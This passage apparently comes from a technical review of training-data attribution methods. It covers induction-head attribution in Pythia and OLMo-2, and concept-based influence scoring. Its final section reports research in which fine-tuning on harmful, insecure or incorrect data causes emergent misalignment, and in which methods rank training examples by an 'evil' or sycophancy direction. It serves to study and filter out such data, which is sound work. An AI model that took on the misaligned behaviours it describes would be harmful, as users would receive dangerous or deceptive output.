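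A text that the filter rejects never gets a score, however influential it is. If the filter keeps 80% of the relevant texts and the second stage finds 90% of those, overall recall is 72%. Grosse and colleagues warn that filtering by shared words hides some of the most interesting cases, in which a model generalises from a text related to the query only at an abstract level. Filtering also makes queries harder to compare, because a difference in their results may come from the filter instead of the model.

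*Under the Influence* (2026) shows that how well keyword search works depends heavily on the query. It tests whether different methods can find training texts with a known property, such as a particular grammatical construction. For sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "herself", keyword search found the right texts every time, while influence methods reached only 30%. For sentences of the form "there is a…", influence methods reached 86% and keyword search did worse. For facts, at most 35% of the influence methods' top ten texts were relevant. These figures measure whether a method finds texts with the chosen property, which may not be the texts that influenced the model most.

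For image generators, *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that choosing candidates by their similarity to the query did not significantly reduce performance. Scoring 100,000 candidates took two GPU-hours per query, compared with 15 minutes for 10,000.

A filter can also learn from influence scores. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small encoder to reproduce a language model's influence rankings. Such an encoder might find relevant texts that share few words with the query, but it would also learn any errors in the rankings.

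Researchers can check a filter by scoring a random sample of the texts it rejected. If none of 10,000 sampled texts has a high score, they can be 95% confident that at most about 300 in every million rejected texts do. If a query depends on only a few unusual texts, the filter could still have rejected all of them.

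## From 2025: tracing a single attention head to its training data

Earlier methods divided a model into blocks mainly to save computation and storage. Since 2025, researchers have also chosen a block because they want to explain that part of the model. Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that copies repeated text and wants to know which training examples produced it. A score for the whole model doesn't identify those examples, because an example can improve the model's predictions without changing that head.

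An attention head has four weight matrices. Two of them turn each token's internal representation into short query and key vectors (this "query" is unrelated to the query of an attribution method). The dot product of the current token's query vector with an earlier token's key vector determines how much the head attends to the earlier token. The other two, the value and output matrices, determine what the head copies from the earlier token into the model's representation of the current one.

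A single head is a very small block. In OLMo-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, each head has about 2.1 million weights, or 0.03% of the total.

### Susceptibilities

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how a head responds to small changes in the training data. They called this response a susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

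The method uses the same kind of random sampling as the Bayesian influence function. Starting from a checkpoint, the program moves the head's weights and keeps all the other weights fixed. Let R be the resulting rise in the model's average loss. The sampler favours movements that raise the loss little, so the average of R depends on how tightly the training data constrains the head. Now suppose that a small share h of the training data is replaced by other text, such as computer code. The susceptibility is

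(1/nβ) × the rate at which the average of R changes as h rises from 0

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low losses. The researcher doesn't have to change the data to calculate this, because the rate can be written as a covariance at the existing checkpoint. For one token in its context, it is

susceptibility = −Cov(R, token's loss − average loss)

The susceptibility is negative if movements that raise the average loss tend to raise this token's loss even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. It is positive if they tend to raise the token's loss less than the average, which suggests that the head makes the token less likely. Baker and colleagues call the first case expression and the second suppression.

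A dataset's susceptibility is the average over its tokens, so expression and suppression can cancel. The same token's susceptibility can have opposite signs in different contexts.

The practical estimate is not exactly a covariance, because one of its averages comes from separate sampling in which all the model's weights vary. This adds a term that probably shifts every head's score in the same direction for a given token, which could make the heads look more alike than they are.

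### Heads and token types in a small model

Baker and colleagues studied a language model with three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, such as code, patents and legal opinions, and calculated every head's susceptibility to each token. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in these susceptibilities.

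| Pattern | Share of variation, first layer | Share, second layer | Main contrast between tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All heads alike |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated patterns | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against other tokens | Includes three heads already linked to bracket matching |

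The second pattern separated all five heads that earlier tests had identified as the induction circuit (two induction heads and three first-layer heads that supply them with information) from the rest. These five tended to favour repeated patterns more than the other heads did. The same separation appeared in four independently trained models.

This is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about what heads do. But the pattern that separates the induction circuit accounts for less than 2% of the variation in either layer, so someone looking at the raw scores would mostly see what the heads have in common. The researchers also knew in advance which heads to look for.

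In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested whether the relationship could be used in reverse. They started with a desired change in the heads and solved for the smallest change in the data that should produce it. For the second pattern, this meant changing the weight of the tokens that the induction circuit favours. Giving those tokens more weight made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Because there are many more tokens than heads, the smallest change is only one of many with the same predicted effect.

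Larger models are harder to study this way. Each head needs its own sampling, and Baker and colleagues report that measuring all 384 heads at one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. The results may also depend heavily on the sampler. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that the standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. When they tightened the settings enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the sampler's built-in assumptions.

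### Mechanistic Data Attribution

Susceptibilities show which kinds of text a head responds to. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead ranked individual training samples by their influence on a chosen head. Their method, MDA, has three stages:

1. Find the head and the part of training in which it forms.
2. Score the training samples by their influence on the head.
3. Examine the highest-scoring samples, then remove or duplicate them and train again.

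To find induction heads, the researchers gave the model random sequences that repeat once. They measured how strongly each token in the second copy attended to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. They analysed the stretch of training from about when this score began to rise above 0.1 until it reached 0.4 to 0.5.

The second stage needs a probe, a number that measures how well the head does its job and changes smoothly with the weights. For an induction head, the probe adds up how much the head's own output raises the model's output for the tokens it should copy. The score is

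influence on the head = −P(head)ᵀ × H(head)⁻¹ × G(i, head)

where P is the gradient of the probe. All three factors include only the head's weights. The minus sign is there because a higher probe value is better, unlike a higher loss, so a positive score means that the sample strengthens the head.

The curvature comes from a modified EK-FAC. EK-FAC usually treats separate matrices as independent, but the query and key weights act only through their product, so Chen and colleagues put these two matrices in one block and kept the curvature between them. They gave the value and output matrices a separate block each and added the three blocks' scores.

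They also studied previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and supply information to induction heads. For these, they used the average attention to the preceding token as the probe and computed the score from only the query and key weights.

### Removing and duplicating samples in Pythia

Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models from scratch with the original settings and data order, but saved checkpoints more often than the public versions did. They scored every example in each window, because scoring only a subset could have missed a rare but important text. The table gives their settings for the induction heads.

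| Parameters | Steps analysed | Samples scored | Samples duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 (9.8%) |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 (12.2%) |

The paper describes the interventions as affecting at most 10% of the samples, but the duplication run on the largest model slightly exceeded this. The deletion run on that model removed 80,000 samples, or 9.8%. These percentages are shares of the samples in the window, which is a small part of the whole training run.

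The researchers deleted a sample by removing its gradient from the update and leaving the rest of the batch unchanged. They duplicated samples by inserting extra copies at a chosen step. Deleting the highest-scoring samples delayed or weakened the heads in all four models, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or adding the same number of random samples had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads.

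The models eventually reached similar induction scores with or without the interventions, so the selected samples affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed.

Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX documents, code and meaningless repeated strings. To test whether the method does more than find repetition, the researchers used a stricter control with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences as the selected samples, and with similar sources and variety of text. The samples selected with MDA still had a larger effect. They were also more effective than samples selected with a simpler probe that measured only the head's attention, and not what it copied.

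These tests are strong evidence that the ranking selects a useful group of samples. They don't test the scores of individual samples, because each run removed or duplicated tens of thousands of samples at once. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence, so a ranking that misplaced many individual samples could still have selected a useful group.

### Samples shared between heads

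In the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues compared the most influential samples for three induction heads and three other heads. The induction heads' lists overlapped substantially with one another but much less with the other heads' lists. The 100,000 samples selected for one induction head also scored about ten times higher for other induction heads than for most of the remaining heads.

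Retraining supported this, since removing or duplicating the samples chosen for one induction head also changed the others. The ranking may therefore identify the data from which a model learns to copy, even though it uses the weights of only one head.

In the 160-million-parameter model, duplicating or removing the samples weakened some heads and strengthened others. One head's induction score fell by 0.26. A researcher who tracked only that head could conclude that the model had become worse at copying, even though other heads had taken over the copying. An average over all the heads could show no change.

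The interventions also changed in-context learning, the model's use of earlier text to make better predictions. Chen and colleagues measured this as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the first 50. Strengthening induction heads improved the score, and weakening them made it worse. This supports the idea that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but repetitive text could also improve it through other parts of the model.

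### Synthetic data and larger models

If the structure of the influential samples matters more than their content, synthetic text with the same structure should also work. Chen and colleagues gave the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new examples. Adding these examples to training raised the induction scores at the end of the window by 10% to 16% in the four models.

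For the 160-million-parameter model, patterns from the smallest model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns from the model itself raised it only to 0.521. This suggests that a small model can identify useful data for a larger one, but the comparison covers only one ability, which appears early in training.

The researchers also applied the method to OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, using 80 and 384 GPU-hours respectively. The highest-scoring samples included repeated phrases, tables of monthly values, lists of search terms and fragments of code. The repetition in these samples seemed more abstract than in those for the smallest Pythia model.

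Retraining models of this size would have taken too much computation, so there is no direct evidence that removing these samples would change the heads. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several studies found only a weak relationship between influence estimates and the effects of reweighting or filtering data in large language models. The OLMo-2 results are therefore best treated as plausible examples of influential data.

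### Frozen and readjusting weights

Restricting the calculation to one head changes what it measures as well as how much computation it takes. Suppose a model has two weights, the first representing the head and the second everything else, and the curvature matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. A training example pulls only on the first weight, with a strength of 1.

If the second weight stays fixed, the first moves until 2 × shift = 1, so it moves by 1/2. This is the inverse of the head's own block. If both weights can move, their shifts have to satisfy

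2 × first shift + 1 × second shift = 1

1 × first shift + 2 × second shift = 0

In the solution, the first weight shifts by 2/3 and the second by −1/3. The 2/3 is the first entry of the full inverse. The head moves further because the rest of the model readjusts and offsets some of the rise in the training loss.

Most training examples also affect parameters outside the head, so ignoring the curvature that links the blocks can reverse the sign of a score, as it can with separate layers.

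The frozen calculation correctly gives the effect the example would have if only the head could learn. The second calculation is closer to what happens in retraining, where every weight can change. MDA chooses samples with the frozen calculation, then tests them by retraining with all weights free to change. Its success in Pythia suggests that this difference did not ruin the choice of samples, but some individual scores could still have the wrong sign.

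There is also evidence that the curvature between parts of a model contains useful information. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues compared the effect of removing two components at once with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The difference tended to vary with the curvature between the two components, and a calculation restricted to one component ignores that curvature.

### Effects that arrive through earlier heads

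Restricting attribution to one head's parameters also misses effects that come through other heads, even if the curvature between heads is zero. For example, an induction head needs information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a training sample that improves the earlier head can make the induction head work better without changing the induction head's weights.

Suppose the strength of copying is a × b, where a is a weight in the previous-token head and b is a weight in the induction head, and both start at 0.5. A sample that raises a to 0.7 and leaves b unchanged increases the strength from 0.25 to 0.35. Its score for the induction head is still zero, because that score includes only changes to b.

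Chen and colleagues considered adding the scores of all the heads along such a path but decided against it, because the total would not distinguish samples that train the previous-token head from those that train the induction head. Scoring the two heads separately would avoid this, though a complete account would also need to track how a change in one head affects the other during later training.

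### Detail that depends on the choice of coordinates

A head's total score also doesn't show the scores of its individual weights. Some of that detail had no fixed meaning, however, because different sets of weights can make a head compute the same function.

The attention between two tokens depends on the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If these are (1, 0) and (3, 4), their dot product is 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−4, 3), and the dot product is still 3. Rotating the query and key matrices in the same way therefore changes nearly all of their entries but leaves the head's attention pattern unchanged.

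The scores of single weights do change. Suppose two query weights receive the same input, and the probe's gradient for them is (1, 1) while the training example's is (1, −1). Ignoring curvature and the overall sign, their scores are 1 and −1, which cancel. After a clockwise rotation of 45 degrees, the gradients are (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), so both scores are zero. The rotation leaves the total at zero and doesn't change what the head does, but there are no longer opposite scores that cancel.

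Large opposing scores inside a head therefore don't necessarily represent two competing functions. Adding them up removes a difference that depends partly on how the weights happen to be written. The same isn't true of adding scores across heads, because each head computes its own attention pattern and these rotations don't mix the heads. Nor is it generally true of neurons in an MLP layer, because the layer transforms each neuron's value separately, so rotating the values first would change its output.

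This argument has two limits. First, Pythia and OLMo-2 encode a token's position by rotating parts of the query and key vectors, so only rotations compatible with this step leave the attention unchanged. Second, AdamW adjusts each weight's update separately, so two versions of a head that behave identically at one checkpoint could develop differently if training continued.

### When useful samples appear and when they have an effect

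The evidence from MDA seems at first to conflict with the stagewise attribution experiments described earlier. In those experiments, Lee and colleagues found that extra weight on repeated patterns could delay induction heads in some periods and speed them up in others. Using MDA, Chen and colleagues found that the influential samples and their scores were spread evenly across the windows they analysed, even though the induction scores rose sharply.

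In the 14-million-parameter model, they then replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. Samples from each period worked better than random replacements, by more than three standard errors. In another run, they ignored the gradients of a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the induction score still rose.

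Both sets of results can be correct because the experiments changed different things. The swaps changed where the samples came from but always used them at the same point in training. Lee and colleagues kept the type of data the same and changed when it received extra weight.

Suppose a useful sample has a value of 1 wherever it appears in the data, and its effect is that value times the model's current sensitivity. If the sensitivity is −1 early in training and +3 later, using the sample early slows the head's development and using it later speeds it up. But swapping one useful sample for another at the same step makes no difference. So the effect of using useful samples can vary during training even if they are spread evenly through the data.

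One would also expect the even spread from shuffled data. The published version of the MDA algorithm takes a single set of weights as input. If every sample is scored at the same weights, the scores can't show whether the model became more or less sensitive during the window.

The run with 95% of the samples masked is good evidence that the head didn't depend on a few irreplaceable texts. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) likewise found no small set of examples that was critical for learning a concept. But the masked run is weak evidence about timing, because the remaining 5% still provided about 51 samples per step, with roughly the usual mix of useful and less useful text. Optimisers in the Adam family also rescale their updates, so removing most of the gradients doesn't necessarily make the steps much smaller.

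Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the schedule does matter. They inserted influential samples into the smallest model's training either all at once after step 900 or evenly between steps 900 and 1,400. Spreading them out worked consistently better. The two schedules differed in both the timing and the concentration of the samples, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

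The data change in *Patterning* is also compatible with both findings. It applied from the start of training, so it covered periods when extra weight might help and periods when it might do harm. A more direct test would take useful samples from several periods and insert each set at several steps. If only the time of insertion mattered, sets inserted at the same step would have similar effects, and the effect of each set would change with the step.

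### Concepts as targets

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) points out that MDA works best when researchers already know which part of the model they want to explain. For a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, they may not know which heads are responsible.

Habibi and colleagues instead predicted when the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would refuse a request, using a linear formula based on 75 features, or recurring patterns in the model's internal activity. They then estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the formula. These estimates show which features an example affects as well as whether it makes refusal more likely. The formula correctly predicted whether the model would refuse only 67.3% of the time on harmful requests, compared with 62.6% for always predicting the more common outcome, so it leaves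 out much of what determines the model's refusals.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) used a direction in the model's activations as the target, which might represent a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. An ordinary influence function estimates which training examples change the loss on a particular answer, and often finds texts that share the answer's wording. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of that loss with the gradient of the activation along the chosen direction. The method still needs a test text, but it scores training examples by their link to the concept instead of to every word in the answer.

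This excludes the layers after the one where the researchers measure the activation, because changing the later layers' weights can't affect an earlier layer's output for the same text. It doesn't restrict the calculation to one head.

### From influence functions to a simple filter

Kowal and colleagues also derived faster approximations. They first ignored the curvature, then the differences in how the weights affect the activations for the test and training texts. This left only the direction and the training example's effect on the activation.

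One resulting method, Projection Difference, compares the activation for the answer in the training data with the activation for the model's own answer. The faster Vector Filter uses only the answer in the training data. Suppose the concept's direction is (1, 0), the activation for the training answer is (3, 1) and the activation for the model's own answer is (2.5, 2). Vector Filter gives a score of 3, while Projection Difference gives 0.5 because the model already expresses most of the concept without training on the example.

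On 1,000 examples, the filter took 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142 seconds. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and an ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds, both excluding the time to prepare the inverse curvature.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets that were half normal and half harmful or incorrect. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. Narrow data like this can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated questions. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, trained again, and used another language model to rate the results.

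Concept Influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The simple filter did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where an incorrect calculation may not look "evil" even if training on it changes the model's behaviour. The filter measures what an example contains but, unlike the gradient methods, doesn't estimate what the model would learn from it.

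Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training examples by features and added up the influence of the examples in each group. They kept separate totals for harmful and normal examples so that the two kinds didn't cancel each other out. For a question about revenge, ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave them to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

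The Vector Filter, the simplest method, did best on a more realistic dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Training on only the 5% that the Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little, though that difference was within the margin of error.
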